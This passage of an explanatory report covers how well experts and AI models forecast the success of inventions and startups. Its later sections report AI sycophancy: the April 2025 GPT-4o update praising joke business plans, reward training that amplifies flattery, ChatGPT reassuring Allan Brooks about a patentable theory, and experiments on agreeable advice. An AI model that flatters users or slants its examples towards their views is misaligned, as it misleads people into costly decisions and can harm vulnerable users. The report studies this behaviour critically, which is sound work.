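In 1996, interviewers telephoned a random sample of people who had used the service between 1977 and 1993. Of the 1,095 who answered, 74 (6.8%) had started selling their invention. According to Åstebro's *Basic statistics on the success rate and profits for independent inventors*, inventions from established firms were four to eight times more likely to reach the market.

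Most of the inventions that reached the market lost money. Åstebro (2003), in *The Return to Independent Invention*, studied 1,091 of these inventions and found that 75 had been sold. Of those, 60% lost money and six earned returns above 1,400%. An investor who had backed all 1,091 would have earned an average of 11.4% before tax, less than the long-run return on early-stage venture capital funds. But an inventor usually has only one idea, and the 60% loss rate implies that only about 30 of the 1,091 inventions, or 2.7%, at least broke even.

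That is several times the rates InventHelp has published, but the figures aren't directly comparable, because Åstebro calculated the return on the whole investment, not only on one firm's fees. The Centre's clients had also chosen to pay for an impartial opinion, so they may differ from a promoter's customers.

### How well the grades predicted outcomes

Åstebro and Koehler compared grades with outcomes for 559 ideas from 1989 to 1993 and for 465 ideas from a second survey, which covered people who used the service between 1994 and 2001. The counts of inventions that reached the market are calculated from the percentages Åstebro and Koehler report. The returns are medians for inventions in the earlier survey that were sold.

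| Grade and advice | Reached market, 1989–93 | Reached market, 1994–2001 | Median return if sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: develop | 20 of 28 (71%) | 0 of 2 | +26% (A and B together) |
| B: may proceed, but collect more data | 9 of 38 (24%) | 6 of 36 (17%) | |
| C: proceed, returns likely modest | 16 of 82 (20%) | 8 of 38 (21%) | −13.2% |
| D: doubtful, not recommended | 14 of 341 (4%) | 26 of 383 (7%) | −28.5% |
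| E: stop | 1 of 70 (1%) | 0 of 6 | – |
| All | 60 of 559 (11%) | 40 of 465 (9%) | −7.3% |

In the earlier period the grades were very informative. The Centre gave a "go" grade to 26% of ideas, including 45 of the 60 that reached the market. An inventor's chance of reaching the market was about 11% before the evaluation, 30% after a "go" and under 4% after a "stop". Davison favoured about two-thirds of ideas, so its approval could have raised the chance by half at most.

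The 71% for grade A is less reliable. Only 28 ideas received that grade, and in Cummer's table for 1977 to 1993, only six of 24 A-rated inventions reached the market. That table fits several older rating scales into the same five grades. Grade C was less encouraging than it sounded, since the typical C-rated invention that reached the market lost money.

The later grades were much less useful, although Åstebro and Koehler describe the forecasts as still accurate. The share of correct verdicts rose slightly, from 78.9% to 81.1%, but when about nine in ten ideas fail, an adviser can be right about 90% of the time by rejecting everything. Only 14 of the 40 later successes had received a "go". A "stop" lowered an inventor's chance of success only from about 9% to 7%, because the Centre now gave 84% of clients that verdict.

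The same caution applies to attempts to replace the analysts with a formula. *The effectiveness of simple decision heuristics* (Åstebro and Elhedhli, 2006) describes a model that counted an idea's good and bad ratings separately and correctly predicted 86% of outcomes in a later period. Whether that improves on the analysts' record depends on how many of the rare successes the model caught. Åstebro and Koehler's regression, which used only four of the criteria, matched the analysts on the years used to build it but fell to 66% on later ones.

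### Whether the advice caused the failures

Inventors who are advised to stop may give up, and their inventions then fail to reach the market whatever their merits. This could explain some of the grades' apparent accuracy. Of 628 inventors who never reached the market and were asked why, 44% said they had followed the Centre's recommendation.

Cummer's figures allow a rough check, because many people ignored the advice. About 400 clients carried on after a D or an E. Even if they account for all 30 sales in those grades, only about 7% of their inventions reached the market. Roughly 220 clients went ahead after an A, B or C, and 44 of the inventions in those grades, or 20%, were sold. The gap is smaller than in the raw figures but still large. People with a good grade may have worked harder or found investors more easily, so the true difference in quality could be even smaller. Åstebro and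 Koehler cite a statistical analysis that found grades had only a small effect of this kind.

### What inventors did after being told to stop

*Inventor Perseverance after Being Told to Quit* (Åstebro, Jeffrey and Adomdza, 2007) found that 29% of inventors kept spending money on their ideas after the Centre advised them to stop, and 51% kept spending time on them.

After the same advice, optimists spent 166% more than pessimists. Past spending also mattered, and people who had already spent $10,000 typically spent another $10,000. Economists call this the sunk-cost bias, since money already spent shouldn't affect whether the next dollar is worth spending. Inventors were more overconfident in their judgement than the general population, but this did not affect whether they continued. In *Why Do Inventors Continue When Experts Say Stop?*, a thesis on the Centre's clients, Adomdza adds that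 the longer people had worked on their inventions, the more they discounted the advice.

These findings suggest that the timing of advice matters. The average client in the first survey had already spent $6,625 on development before the evaluation. Someone who asks an AI assistant about an idea on the day it occurs to them has spent nothing, and may find it easier to accept a "no".

Åstebro, Jeffrey and Adomdza call the advice "highly diagnostic", which fits the 1989–93 results better than the later ones, but their data came from the second survey. In that survey, 7% of D-rated ideas reached the market, compared with 9% of all ideas. Ignoring a D was therefore less unreasonable than it looks, although the few D-rated inventions sold in the earlier years mostly lost money.

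The second survey also has a weaker sample, because researchers never found four-fifths of the clients. *Business Partners, Financing, and the Commercialization of Inventions* (2012), which draws on the same interviews, reports that they started with 6,405 inventors, found current addresses for 1,352 and completed 830 interviews. Weighting the results for who could be traced and who answered made little difference to that paper's conclusions.

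Cummer wondered whether the Centre should word its "stop" advice more firmly. He hesitated because many people need to go through the process to learn, and might miss something useful if they gave up. The service seems to have been worth its price even with half its clients carrying on. Åstebro and Gerchak (2001), in *Profitable Advice*, estimated that under plausible conditions an evaluation was worth more to the inventor than both the fee and the full cost of providing it.

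### Knowing the odds and picking the winners

To forecast a venture's success well, an adviser must know the base rate, so that the forecasts are about right on average, and be able to tell good ideas from bad ones. An adviser who gives every inventor an 11% chance of reaching the market has the base rate right but can't help anyone choose between two ideas. If an adviser ranks ideas perfectly but tells the inventors with the best tenth that they have a 90% chance, when the truth is 40%, this will lead many of them to invest too much.

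Åstebro and Koehler concluded that the Centre's analysts were good at ranking but poor at judging the odds of success. The analysts looked for a few similar cases in their library but never counted how all the cases had turned out. They received no base-rate figures until 1997, although the senior analyst had guessed fairly accurately that under 10% would succeed. HEC Paris' *Entrepreneurs Need a Scientific Way to Decide*, based on an interview with Åstebro, contrasts startup evaluators with weather forecasters, who learn from regular feedback.

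The evidence that the analysts were overoptimistic is indirect, because they never stated a probability. Åstebro and Koehler used a statistical model to estimate how likely each idea was to receive a "go", then treated that estimate as the analyst's forecast of the idea's chance of reaching the market. By this measure, an analyst who recommends a cheap, part-time effort on an idea with a 20% chance of reaching the market looks overconfident, even though the recommendation could be sensible.

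Still, their remedy is simple. An organisation can record how often ideas with each grade succeeded and give the client that percentage along with the grade. This corrects the odds without requiring the analysts to get better at ranking ideas.

### PHBench: AI forecasts of startup funding

In *PHBench*, Ihlamur, Griffin and Chen (2026) tested whether AI models could forecast which startups would raise money. They collected 67,292 launches from Product Hunt, a website where companies present new products and users vote for them. Only 528 launches (0.78%) were followed within 18 months by a Series A round, usually a startup's first large investment from venture capital firms.

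The researchers gave three of Google's Gemini models 11 facts about each launch, such as its category, votes, comments and number of makers. They removed names and descriptions so that the models could not use memorized information about which companies had succeeded. They also gave the models the base rate. They compared the models with a logistic regression, a standard statistical method, trained on about 47,000 other launches.

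| Forecaster | Average forecast | Ranked a success above a failure | Successes in its top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.3% | 69.7% of the time | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.5% | 71.3% | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.5% | 72.5% | 2 |
| Logistic regression | – | 82.5% | 5 |

The third column is the chance that a forecaster scores a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would give 50%. The Gemini models separated strong launches from weak ones to some extent, but none ranked the whole list as well as the regression. Gemini 3 Flash's top 50 included one more success than the regression's, but this difference could easily be luck because the comparison included only 53 successes.

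The average forecasts were close to the true rate, but the researchers had told the models the odds of success, so the result is little evidence that the models could estimate those odds unaided. A founder who asks an assistant about a new app is unlikely to mention that fewer than 1% of launches lead to a Series A.

PHBench is also a hard test of ranking. The regression had thousands of past launches to learn from, while the Gemini models had none and received only one style of prompt. Two of them could not reason before answering, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had only 128 tokens for reasoning, about a short paragraph. Its poor result is therefore weak evidence about what a capable model could do with more room to reason, and newer models may do better. Ihlamur and colleagues plan tests with fuller descriptions.

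### What models can do with more information

Models seem to do better when they are given more information about the people involved. Ihlamur and colleagues summarise an earlier test, VCBench, which used 9,000 anonymised founder profiles. The founders picked by one model, DeepSeek-V3, succeeded at six times the average rate, compared with 2.9 times for leading venture capital firms and 1.7 times for Y Combinator, a startup investor. VCBench did not include a trained regression, so it can't show whether a simple formula would have done as well.

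Information about the people behind an invention may matter as much as information about the idea. In the second Canadian survey, 30% of inventors who took on business partners reached the market, compared with 6% of those who worked alone. Better ideas probably attract partners, but even by the most cautious estimate in the 2012 paper, having partners roughly doubled the chance of reaching the market. The Centre's analysts avoided contact with inventors, so they would have missed much of the information about people.

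Csaszar and colleagues' finding that AI ratings of business plans correlate with investors' ratings is also encouraging, but it doesn't show that the AI ratings are accurate. Åstebro and Koehler cite a study of 51 experienced venture capitalists whose predictions were correct between 17% and 40% of the time on average, while a formula that gave every factor equal weight was correct 60% of the time. A model whose predictions closely matched theirs would have repeated many of their mistakes.

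Base rates also change. In PHBench, 1.29% of launches in 2020 led to a Series A, but only 0.50% of those in 2022, after venture funding had contracted. Lu and colleagues also cite a study of 291,314 Product Hunt launches in which the share of distinctive products fell from 25% to 16% after ChatGPT's release. If more founders are now launching similar products, past success rates may overstate the chances of some kinds of new venture.

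An assistant that cites success rates must choose figures for the right outcome as well as the right year. Most small businesses never seek venture capital, so a 0.78% chance of raising a Series A is almost no help in judging a bakery's prospects. The Canadian figures of about 7% for reaching the market and 3% for at least breaking even are more relevant to an inventor with a kitchen gadget, despite their age.

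The Canadian records could also provide a more realistic test of AI advice. They cover more than 1,000 ideas, each with an expert grade and a known outcome, and most of the inventions are too obscure for a model to remember. Researchers could give a model the inventor's own description, leave out the base rate and ask for the idea's chance of reaching the market. A current model would benefit somewhat from knowing which kinds of product later became popular, but the results would show whether it could match analysts who spent five to seven hours on each idea.

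## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: an assistant that praised bad business ideas

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. For a few days, the new version lavishly praised the ideas people showed it, including business plans they had made up as jokes. The Canadian Innovation Centre had done almost the opposite in its later years, when it told 84% of inventors to stop.

### The joke product and the rollback

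OpenAI released the update over 24 and 25 April. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was flattering them absurdly. One of them had proposed selling literal "shit on a stick" as a novelty gift. The software developer Simon Willison saved part of ChatGPT's reply on his blog, in *7 posts tagged “sycophancy”*. The reply called the idea "genius" and told the user they had "clearly thought through every critical piece", listing production, safety, marketing and positioning. According to the title of the user's Reddit post, ChatGPT also recommended putting $30,000 into it.

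The list of things the user had supposedly thought through makes the praise read like the result of a review. Other replies were milder. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that when another user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT answered that the idea "has potential". The New York Times investigation was based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

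By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer adds to every conversation. It replaced an instruction to "match the user's vibe" with one to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". OpenAI later confirmed that the old wording, which many people had blamed, had not caused the problem. On Monday the company began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about a day.

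The rollback removed the most extreme flattery but left hundreds of millions of people with a milder form of it. The restored version dated from late March and was one of "the last couple of" updates that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described as too flattering. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding.

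### How training on approval produces flattery

OpenAI explained the episode twice. Its first post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback", which had made the model's replies "overly supportive but disingenuous". The second, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), described how the company trains its models:

1. OpenAI starts with a base model, which has learned to predict text.
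2. It trains this model to imitate good replies written by people or by other models.
3. It gives the model prompts, rates the replies, and adjusts the model so that highly rated replies become more likely. This step is called reinforcement learning.

The ratings in the third step combine several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. People cannot rate every practice reply, so developers commonly train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which replies people would prefer. In the standard method, the reward model gives each reply a score, and the scores must fit this formula:

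chance that people prefer reply A to reply B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If people prefer a flattering reply to a frank one 55% of the time, the reward model learns to score the flattering reply about 0.2 points higher. Reinforcement learning keeps pushing the assistant towards the higher-scoring reply, even when the difference is this small. Even though nobody at the company asked for flattery, the assistant can end up flattering people far more than 55% of the time unless another signal or a limit on the training holds it back.

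In the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes that this and other changes weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

An invented example shows how a change in weights can have this effect. A founder presents a weak business plan, and the model considers two replies:

| Reply | Accuracy score | Approval score | Total if accuracy counts for 80% | Total if accuracy counts for 40% |
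|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the plan's main flaw | 8 | 5 | 7.4 | 6.2 |
| Calls the plan brilliant | 4 | 9 | 5.0 | 7.0 |

Neither reply has changed, but the flattering one wins once accuracy counts for less than half of the total.

Users also click the thumbs-up button too early, when they have just read the reply and have not yet spent any money on the plan. World Patent Marketing's early customer reviews had the same weakness.

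OpenAI thought the problem may have come from a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial separately. Besides using data from the feedback buttons, it had changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations.

### How strongly people prefer agreement

This explanation assumes that people reward agreement. They do, but *From Preference Data to Personalization*, by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026), found that the preference is weak. An AI grader scored how much replies agreed with the user in three collections of human judgments. The table compares the replies people preferred with the alternatives.

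| Collection | Preferred reply agreed more | Both agreed equally | Preferred reply agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid crowdworkers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena (users of a public website) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment (people in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, people chose the more agreeable reply about 59% of the time in the first two collections and 52% in the third. Some of these choices were sensible because the user was right. But when users made invalid moral or personal claims, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured agreement by 23 percentage points, while the Community Alignment participants slightly favoured disagreement. So the result depends partly on whom a developer asks and how.

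These figures do not rule out OpenAI's explanation, since training can amplify a small preference. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on the human judgments, so they did not test the explanation directly.

The researchers showed that flattery can arise without any human ratings. Many developers use an AI judge to grade practice replies against written criteria. When the researchers asked a model to write criteria for "supportiveness", the criteria rewarded replies that "validate their views" and penalised those that challenged the user. The researchers trained a small model on criteria for 20 values such as supportiveness and empathy and, separately, on criteria for the opposite values. Models trained on the 20 values wrongly agreed with users 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposites. The researchers had picked values likely to increase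 wrongful agreement, and 20 random values had mixed effects.

### What the tests and testers missed

Before releasing an update, OpenAI tests it on sets of standard questions and runs an A/B test, giving the update to a small share of users and comparing their behaviour with that of people using the old version. Experienced staff also talk to the model to form their own impressions, which the company calls a "vibe check".

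The April update did well on the standard test questions, and users in the A/B test liked it. But none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, although its rival Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the favourable results and released the update.

OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel on the messaging service Slack to discuss the update's sycophancy. If the employees are right, some staff had identified the problem before the release, and the company underestimated it.

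A/B tests are also a poor way to detect bad business advice. They record whether people liked a reply or came back the next day, and a founder who receives false encouragement may do both. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the A/B results look good.

### Ratings, repeat use and revenue

Critics often say that developers make assistants flattering to increase "engagement", which can mean higher ratings, longer or more frequent use, or more revenue. The evidence for each is different.

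The evidence is strongest for user ratings as a cause of the flattery. OpenAI said that user feedback had probably amplified it, and its staff concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. A charity with no commercial motive, which wanted only to give helpful answers, could train on the same ratings and get the same result.

OpenAI seems to have released the update partly because it increased repeat use. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure inside the company. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that A/B testers were more likely to return daily to the version OpenAI chose than to the alternatives. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that its newer, safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

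There is much less evidence that OpenAI trained the model to prolong conversations. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that the company cares less about how long people spend in ChatGPT than about whether they did what they came to do, although it tracks whether they return. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that such tests have probably done little to shape models, because each one supplies only one bit of information (whether to adopt a proposed update). This is a good reason to doubt that A/B tests created the flattery, although a single decision to adopt an update was enough to give most of ChatGPT's users a very flattering model.

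The evidence for direct revenue is weakest. OpenAI says that people whom ChatGPT helps will decide to subscribe "for the long haul", which is true of most subscription services. In the one reported case of ChatGPT combining praise with a sales pitch, that of Allan Brooks (described below), a single user's conversations cannot show that OpenAI trained the model to sell. Unlike an invention promoter, OpenAI earns the same subscription fee whether or not the user launches a product.

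### ChatGPT after the rollback

ChatGPT's later advice on bad business ideas was inconsistent. When one user said he was quitting his job to match people who had spare lids with people who had spare jars, ChatGPT told him not to quit. When he claimed to have emailed his boss, it urged him to ask for the job back. Tangermann then tried some ideas of his own in *What Happens If You Tell ChatGPT You’re Quitting Your Job*. ChatGPT warned him that mailing people's spare coins to a central pool could cost more than the coins were worth and might attract regulators. But it praised his plan to peel oranges for a living, and replied "Wow, you went all in — respect!" when he said he had quit his job to do it.

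In August 2025, OpenAI made a new model, GPT-5, the default. It validated users less than GPT-4o did, and some complained that it was cold. Their protests persuaded OpenAI to keep GPT-4o available for a time. According to Fortune (2026), the company later announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, when 0.1% of users, perhaps 100,000 people, still chose it every day. Still, the protests suggest that a developer can lose some goodwill by making its assistant more candid.

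### Written rules and measured rates

Before the April update, OpenAI already had a rule against sycophancy in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) quotes a passage that applies well to founders, which says the assistant should be a "firm sounding board" rather than "a sponge that doles out praise" when users ask for a critique of their ideas. The April model broke this rule repeatedly, and OpenAI had not tested whether it would comply.

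In *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, also points out that training a model against sycophancy may only teach it to avoid sycophancy that people will notice. A founder would probably laugh at being called a genius for a silly product, but might believe a sober report that exaggerates the market's size.

LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy* describes a project by MIT researchers that makes a similar distinction between verbal sycophancy, meaning flattery and reassurance, and numerical sycophancy, in which the model moves its factual answer towards the user's belief. An assistant could warmly encourage an inventor while giving the invention a realistic 7% chance of reaching the market, and this would do less harm than leaving out the compliments and saying 40%.

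Anthropic's published criteria cover both kinds. The company studied conversations in which people asked its assistant Claude for personal guidance. It used an automatic classifier to check whether Claude pushed back, kept its position when challenged, spoke frankly and gave praise "proportional to the merit of ideas". Willison quoted the study in May 2026. It found sycophancy in 9% of conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Anthropic was measuring its own product, and the classifier would have to assess a business plan accurately to tell whether praise for it was proportional.

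For an outside comparison, Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Opus, messages designed to tempt them into agreeing with claims they should have challenged. The models wrongly agreed between 0.2% and 48% of the time, so sycophancy is not inevitable in assistants. These rates don't show how often it happens in ordinary use, because the messages were deliberately difficult.

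The models in the study also wrongly agreed with 34% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14% from those who seemed open to it. A founder who says they have already decided may therefore get less pushback. Adding a short profile of the user just before the message raised the average rate of wrong agreement by seven percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21 for GPT-4o Mini. An assistant that remembers a founder's hopes from earlier conversations might be affected similarly, although the profiles in the study were artificial.

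Outsiders still know little about how developers adjust their models. In July 2025 Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them. In 2026 Raphaël Raux, one of the MIT researchers, made the same complaint about leading developers in general.

### Allan Brooks and the theory worth patenting

The most detailed account of someone acting on an assistant's praise concerns Allan Brooks, a recruiter who lives near Toronto. His case began on 6 May 2025, a week after the rollback, so the withdrawn update cannot have caused it.

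Brooks asked ChatGPT about the number pi and then suggested that numbers might change over time, which ChatGPT treated as a major discovery. Milton's *Man vs. Machine* (2026) reports that within two days ChatGPT told him he had something worth patenting, which he could license to technology companies, universities and research laboratories. It then proposed applying the theory to cryptography and said he would need a paid plan, at $275 a year, to continue, and he bought one. Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025), filed in his lawsuit against OpenAI, quotes ChatGPT as promising that the upgrade would "remove friction" and let them work "almost like lab partners".

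Up to this point, his experience resembles that of an invention promoter's customer. He was an amateur with an untested idea who received specific praise, heard about patents and licences, and then paid for more help. He told a friend that he expected to get rich from licensing.

The complaint alleges that Brooks asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times in about four weeks, and that it reassured him every time. Adler later ran one long conversation through OpenAI's classifiers, which flagged 83% of ChatGPT's more than 200 messages for "over-validation". The share varied between conversations.

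A second assistant, Google's Gemini, helped him only when he changed the question. When he first described the theory, Gemini replied that if the theory worked, he would be a genius almost without precedent. About a week later he asked more neutrally how likely it was that such a discovery was wrong, and Gemini put the chance that it was real at "approaching 0%". The complaint mentions only the second answer, but Milton reports both.

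By then Brooks was in a mental health crisis. He was spending more than ten hours a day on ChatGPT, barely eating, and warning security agencies that he had broken the world's encryption. He came to believe he was under surveillance and had decoded a message from aliens. The complaint alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be addictive and that Brooks suffered "devastating financial, reputational, and emotional harm." No court has ruled on these claims. OpenAI called the situations described in this and related lawsuits "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it was reviewing the filings (Fortune, 2025).

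Brooks's crisis makes his case unrepresentative of ordinary founders. Most people who ask an assistant about a café or an app don't talk to it for 300 hours in three weeks, and his main losses were his health, reputation and performance at work rather than money invested in a venture. His early exchanges about patents are more relevant because they took place before the worst of his delusions.

### Other reported losses

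Hannah Madden's lawyers at Tech Justice Law allege that ChatGPT pushed her to quit her job at a technology company and brought her to financial ruin. They also say it convinced her that her friends were not real and that she was not human. She had been asking about spiritual matters, so her case is even weaker evidence than Brooks's about advice on business plans. Tech Justice Law says a San Francisco court has been handling her case together with similar lawsuits since February 2026.

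A lawsuit from July 2026 is closer to an ordinary commercial dispute. Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* (2026) reports that a California business owner accuses OpenAI of misrepresenting ChatGPT's ability to give reliable business and legal advice. But the complaint concerns faulty guidance, which a model can give without flattering the user.

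Reporters and lawyers are more likely to hear about extreme cases. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and such crises leave hospital records and worried relatives. A founder who loses $20,000 on a shop after a few encouraging replies may blame the location or the economy and never mention the assistant. The FTC could estimate what Davison's customers had lost because they had all paid Davison, but a founder who follows an assistant's advice pays landlords, suppliers and web designers, and the assistant's developer has no record of those payments.

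## Experiments on AI flattery and business advice

Unlike lawsuits and newspaper interviews, experiments can show what people would have done if an assistant had flattered them less, because researchers randomly assign the kind of advice each person receives. Four recent experiments tested how AI advice affects people's judgement or their businesses. Their results seem at first to contradict each other.

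### How often models take the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared 11 AI models with people. They gave the models 11,587 messages and measured how often a reply explicitly endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

| Type of message | Number | Endorsed by people | Endorsed by models |
|---|---|---|---|
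| Open-ended requests for advice | 3,027 | 39% | 48% more than people |
| Reddit posts whose writers other users had judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Statements describing deception, illegality or other harm | 6,560 | – | 47% |

Overall, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This figure looks like the average of the three in the last column, so it is probably a gap of 49 percentage points, not a ratio. A ratio can't be calculated for the Reddit posts because the human rate was zero. If the figure is a percentage-point gap, the models endorsed about 87% of the actions in ordinary requests for advice.

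That rate leaves out replies that neither endorsed nor rejected the action. The typical model gave a clear verdict on only 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice, or 29%. The human rate is zero by design, because the researchers chose only posts whose writers had already lost the vote.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) measured sycophancy by counting the arguments models gave for and against the user's side of a decision. They wrote 60 opening messages in which a user leaned towards one side, and sent them to 102 models from 17 companies, including several released in 2026. Every model gave more arguments for the user's side than against it. Among models released since 2024, there was no significant upward or downward trend in sycophancy.

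### When agreement makes people surer

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, 1,605 participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute taken from Reddit. Each read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people described a real conflict from their lives and discussed it with a model whose replies either took their side or expressed disapproval.

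People who received the endorsement felt more in the right than those who received criticism, by 62% and 43% in the imagined disputes and 25% in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends, by 28% and 21% in the imagined disputes and 10% in the real ones. Among participants who wrote a letter to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had read an endorsement apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read criticism.

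A warm, human-like reply influenced people's judgement no more than a neutral, machine-like one. People trusted a reply less when the researchers said it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much. This suggests that a notice about AI's limits may not protect users.

Cheng and colleagues compared flattery only with disapproval. They had no group that decided without AI, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from flattery making people surer and how much from criticism making them doubt themselves. They considered a neutral reply but found that people often took neutrality as approval. A founder might also take a noncommittal answer about a business plan as approval.

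### How true examples can mislead

An assistant can also mislead people without saying anything false. Batista and Griffiths (2026) demonstrated this in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, using a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. They told 557 people that the numbers 2-4-6 followed a hidden rule. The rule was that all three numbers were even. In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The first round used 2-4-6, and an AI model, GPT-5.1, supplied the sequences for the other two.

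The researchers randomly assigned people to five versions of the assistant.

| How the assistant behaved | People who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gave random even numbers, whatever the person guessed | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Gave sequences that contradicted the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Praised the person, with no instructions about sequences | 11.8% | – |
| Gave sequences that fitted the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
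| Ordinary chatbot | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who received random examples found the rule five times as often as those who used the ordinary chatbot. They also became much less confident, which was justified because most had started with a wrong guess. Users of the ordinary chatbot became slightly more confident, even though almost none of them found the rule.

Batista and Griffiths argue that this can happen even to someone who reasons perfectly, if they don't realise how the assistant chose its examples. Suppose a person thinks two rules are equally likely: "even numbers that go up by two" and "any even numbers". For simplicity, suppose that ten sequences fit the first rule and 1,000 fit the second. If someone picks a sequence at random from those that fit the true rule, the chance of getting 8-10-12 is one in ten under the first rule and one in 1,000 under the second. Seeing 8-10-12 should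 therefore raise the person's belief in the first rule from 50% to 99%.

But if the assistant picked 8-10-12 because the person had guessed "go up by two", it would have picked that sequence under either rule. The example is then no evidence for the guess, and the person should still be only 50% confident in it. A random sequence such as 14-2-40 would have ruled out the wrong guess immediately.

Batista and Griffiths also showed mathematically that the average beliefs of a large group of such users would not change. Each person would grow more certain of their own guess, but the group would get no closer to the truth.

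The business equivalent would be a founder who believes people want subscription boxes and asks for examples of the market's strength. An assistant that lists five successful companies may be accurate about all five, but a random selection would include some that had closed.

The fivefold difference calls for some caution because it comes from an exploratory comparison that the researchers had not named as a hypothesis in advance. In their planned comparison, 5.9% of people using the ordinary chatbot found the rule, against 14.1% of those using the chatbot that contradicted their guesses, and the difference was only just statistically significant. People who received random sequences were also the most likely to leave early, with 16% not giving a final confidence rating. Even if all of those people had failed to find the rule, about 25% of the group would have succeeded, roughly four times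 the ordinary chatbot's rate.

The assistant instructed to praise people did no worse than the ordinary one, which suggests that the choice of examples did more harm than the compliments. This fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that a warm tone had little effect on judgement. Conlon and Schwardmann similarly found that the share of arguments on the user's side best predicted how advice affected people's decisions, while flattering language was the worst predictor. An assistant that stopped calling ideas brilliant but kept listing only their strengths might therefore do nearly as much damage.

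### When flattering advice moves people back

Many researchers feared that sycophantic advice would push people further in whatever direction they already leaned. Conlon and Schwardmann tested this in March 2026 with 1,510 US adults and 30 kinds of decision. The decisions, many of which carried small cash rewards, included how much to invest in a fund, how much stock to produce when demand is uncertain, what earnings to forecast for a company, and how much of $3 to give a stranger.

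Each person faced ten of the decisions. For each one they:

1. read the problem and said which way they were leaning;
2. went straight to the decision, or first chatted for about three minutes with either an ordinary assistant or one with instructions to be more sycophantic;
3. made their final choice.

The researchers then compared people who had leaned in opposite directions. For the decision about the stranger, which economists call the dictator game, they compared the average gift from people who had leaned towards generosity with the average gift from people who had leaned towards keeping the money. If the assistant pushes everyone further in the direction they already leaned, the gap between the two averages should grow.

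The researchers measured the gap in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely choices varied among people who did not chat. This put all 30 decisions on one scale. The gaps for the two groups who chatted are calculated from the reported effects.

| Condition | Arguments on the user's side | Gap between opposite groups |
|---|---|---|
| No chat | – | 1.03 standard deviations |
| Ordinary assistant | 62% | 0.81 |
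| More sycophantic assistant | 77% | 1.00 |

The ordinary assistant was clearly sycophantic, yet it narrowed the gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. People on both sides moved towards the middle by similar amounts. With the more sycophantic assistant, the gap was almost the same as it would have been without any advice.

This result surprised specialists. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% had predicted that the assistant would push people further apart. But the survey raised the subject of sycophancy first, which may have encouraged that answer.

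The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 decisions, although the change was at least marginally significant in only ten. The only marginally significant widening was in a decision about how much people would pay for two bags of coffee. With 30 decisions, one or two such results would be likely by chance.

The estimate depends on how the researchers treated three yes-or-no decisions. Answers to such questions would move towards the middle even if advice only made people answer more randomly. When the researchers replaced those answers with people's stated certainty, the narrowing fell to 0.13 standard deviations, still in the opposite direction from what most experts predicted.

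### Why people were not carried away

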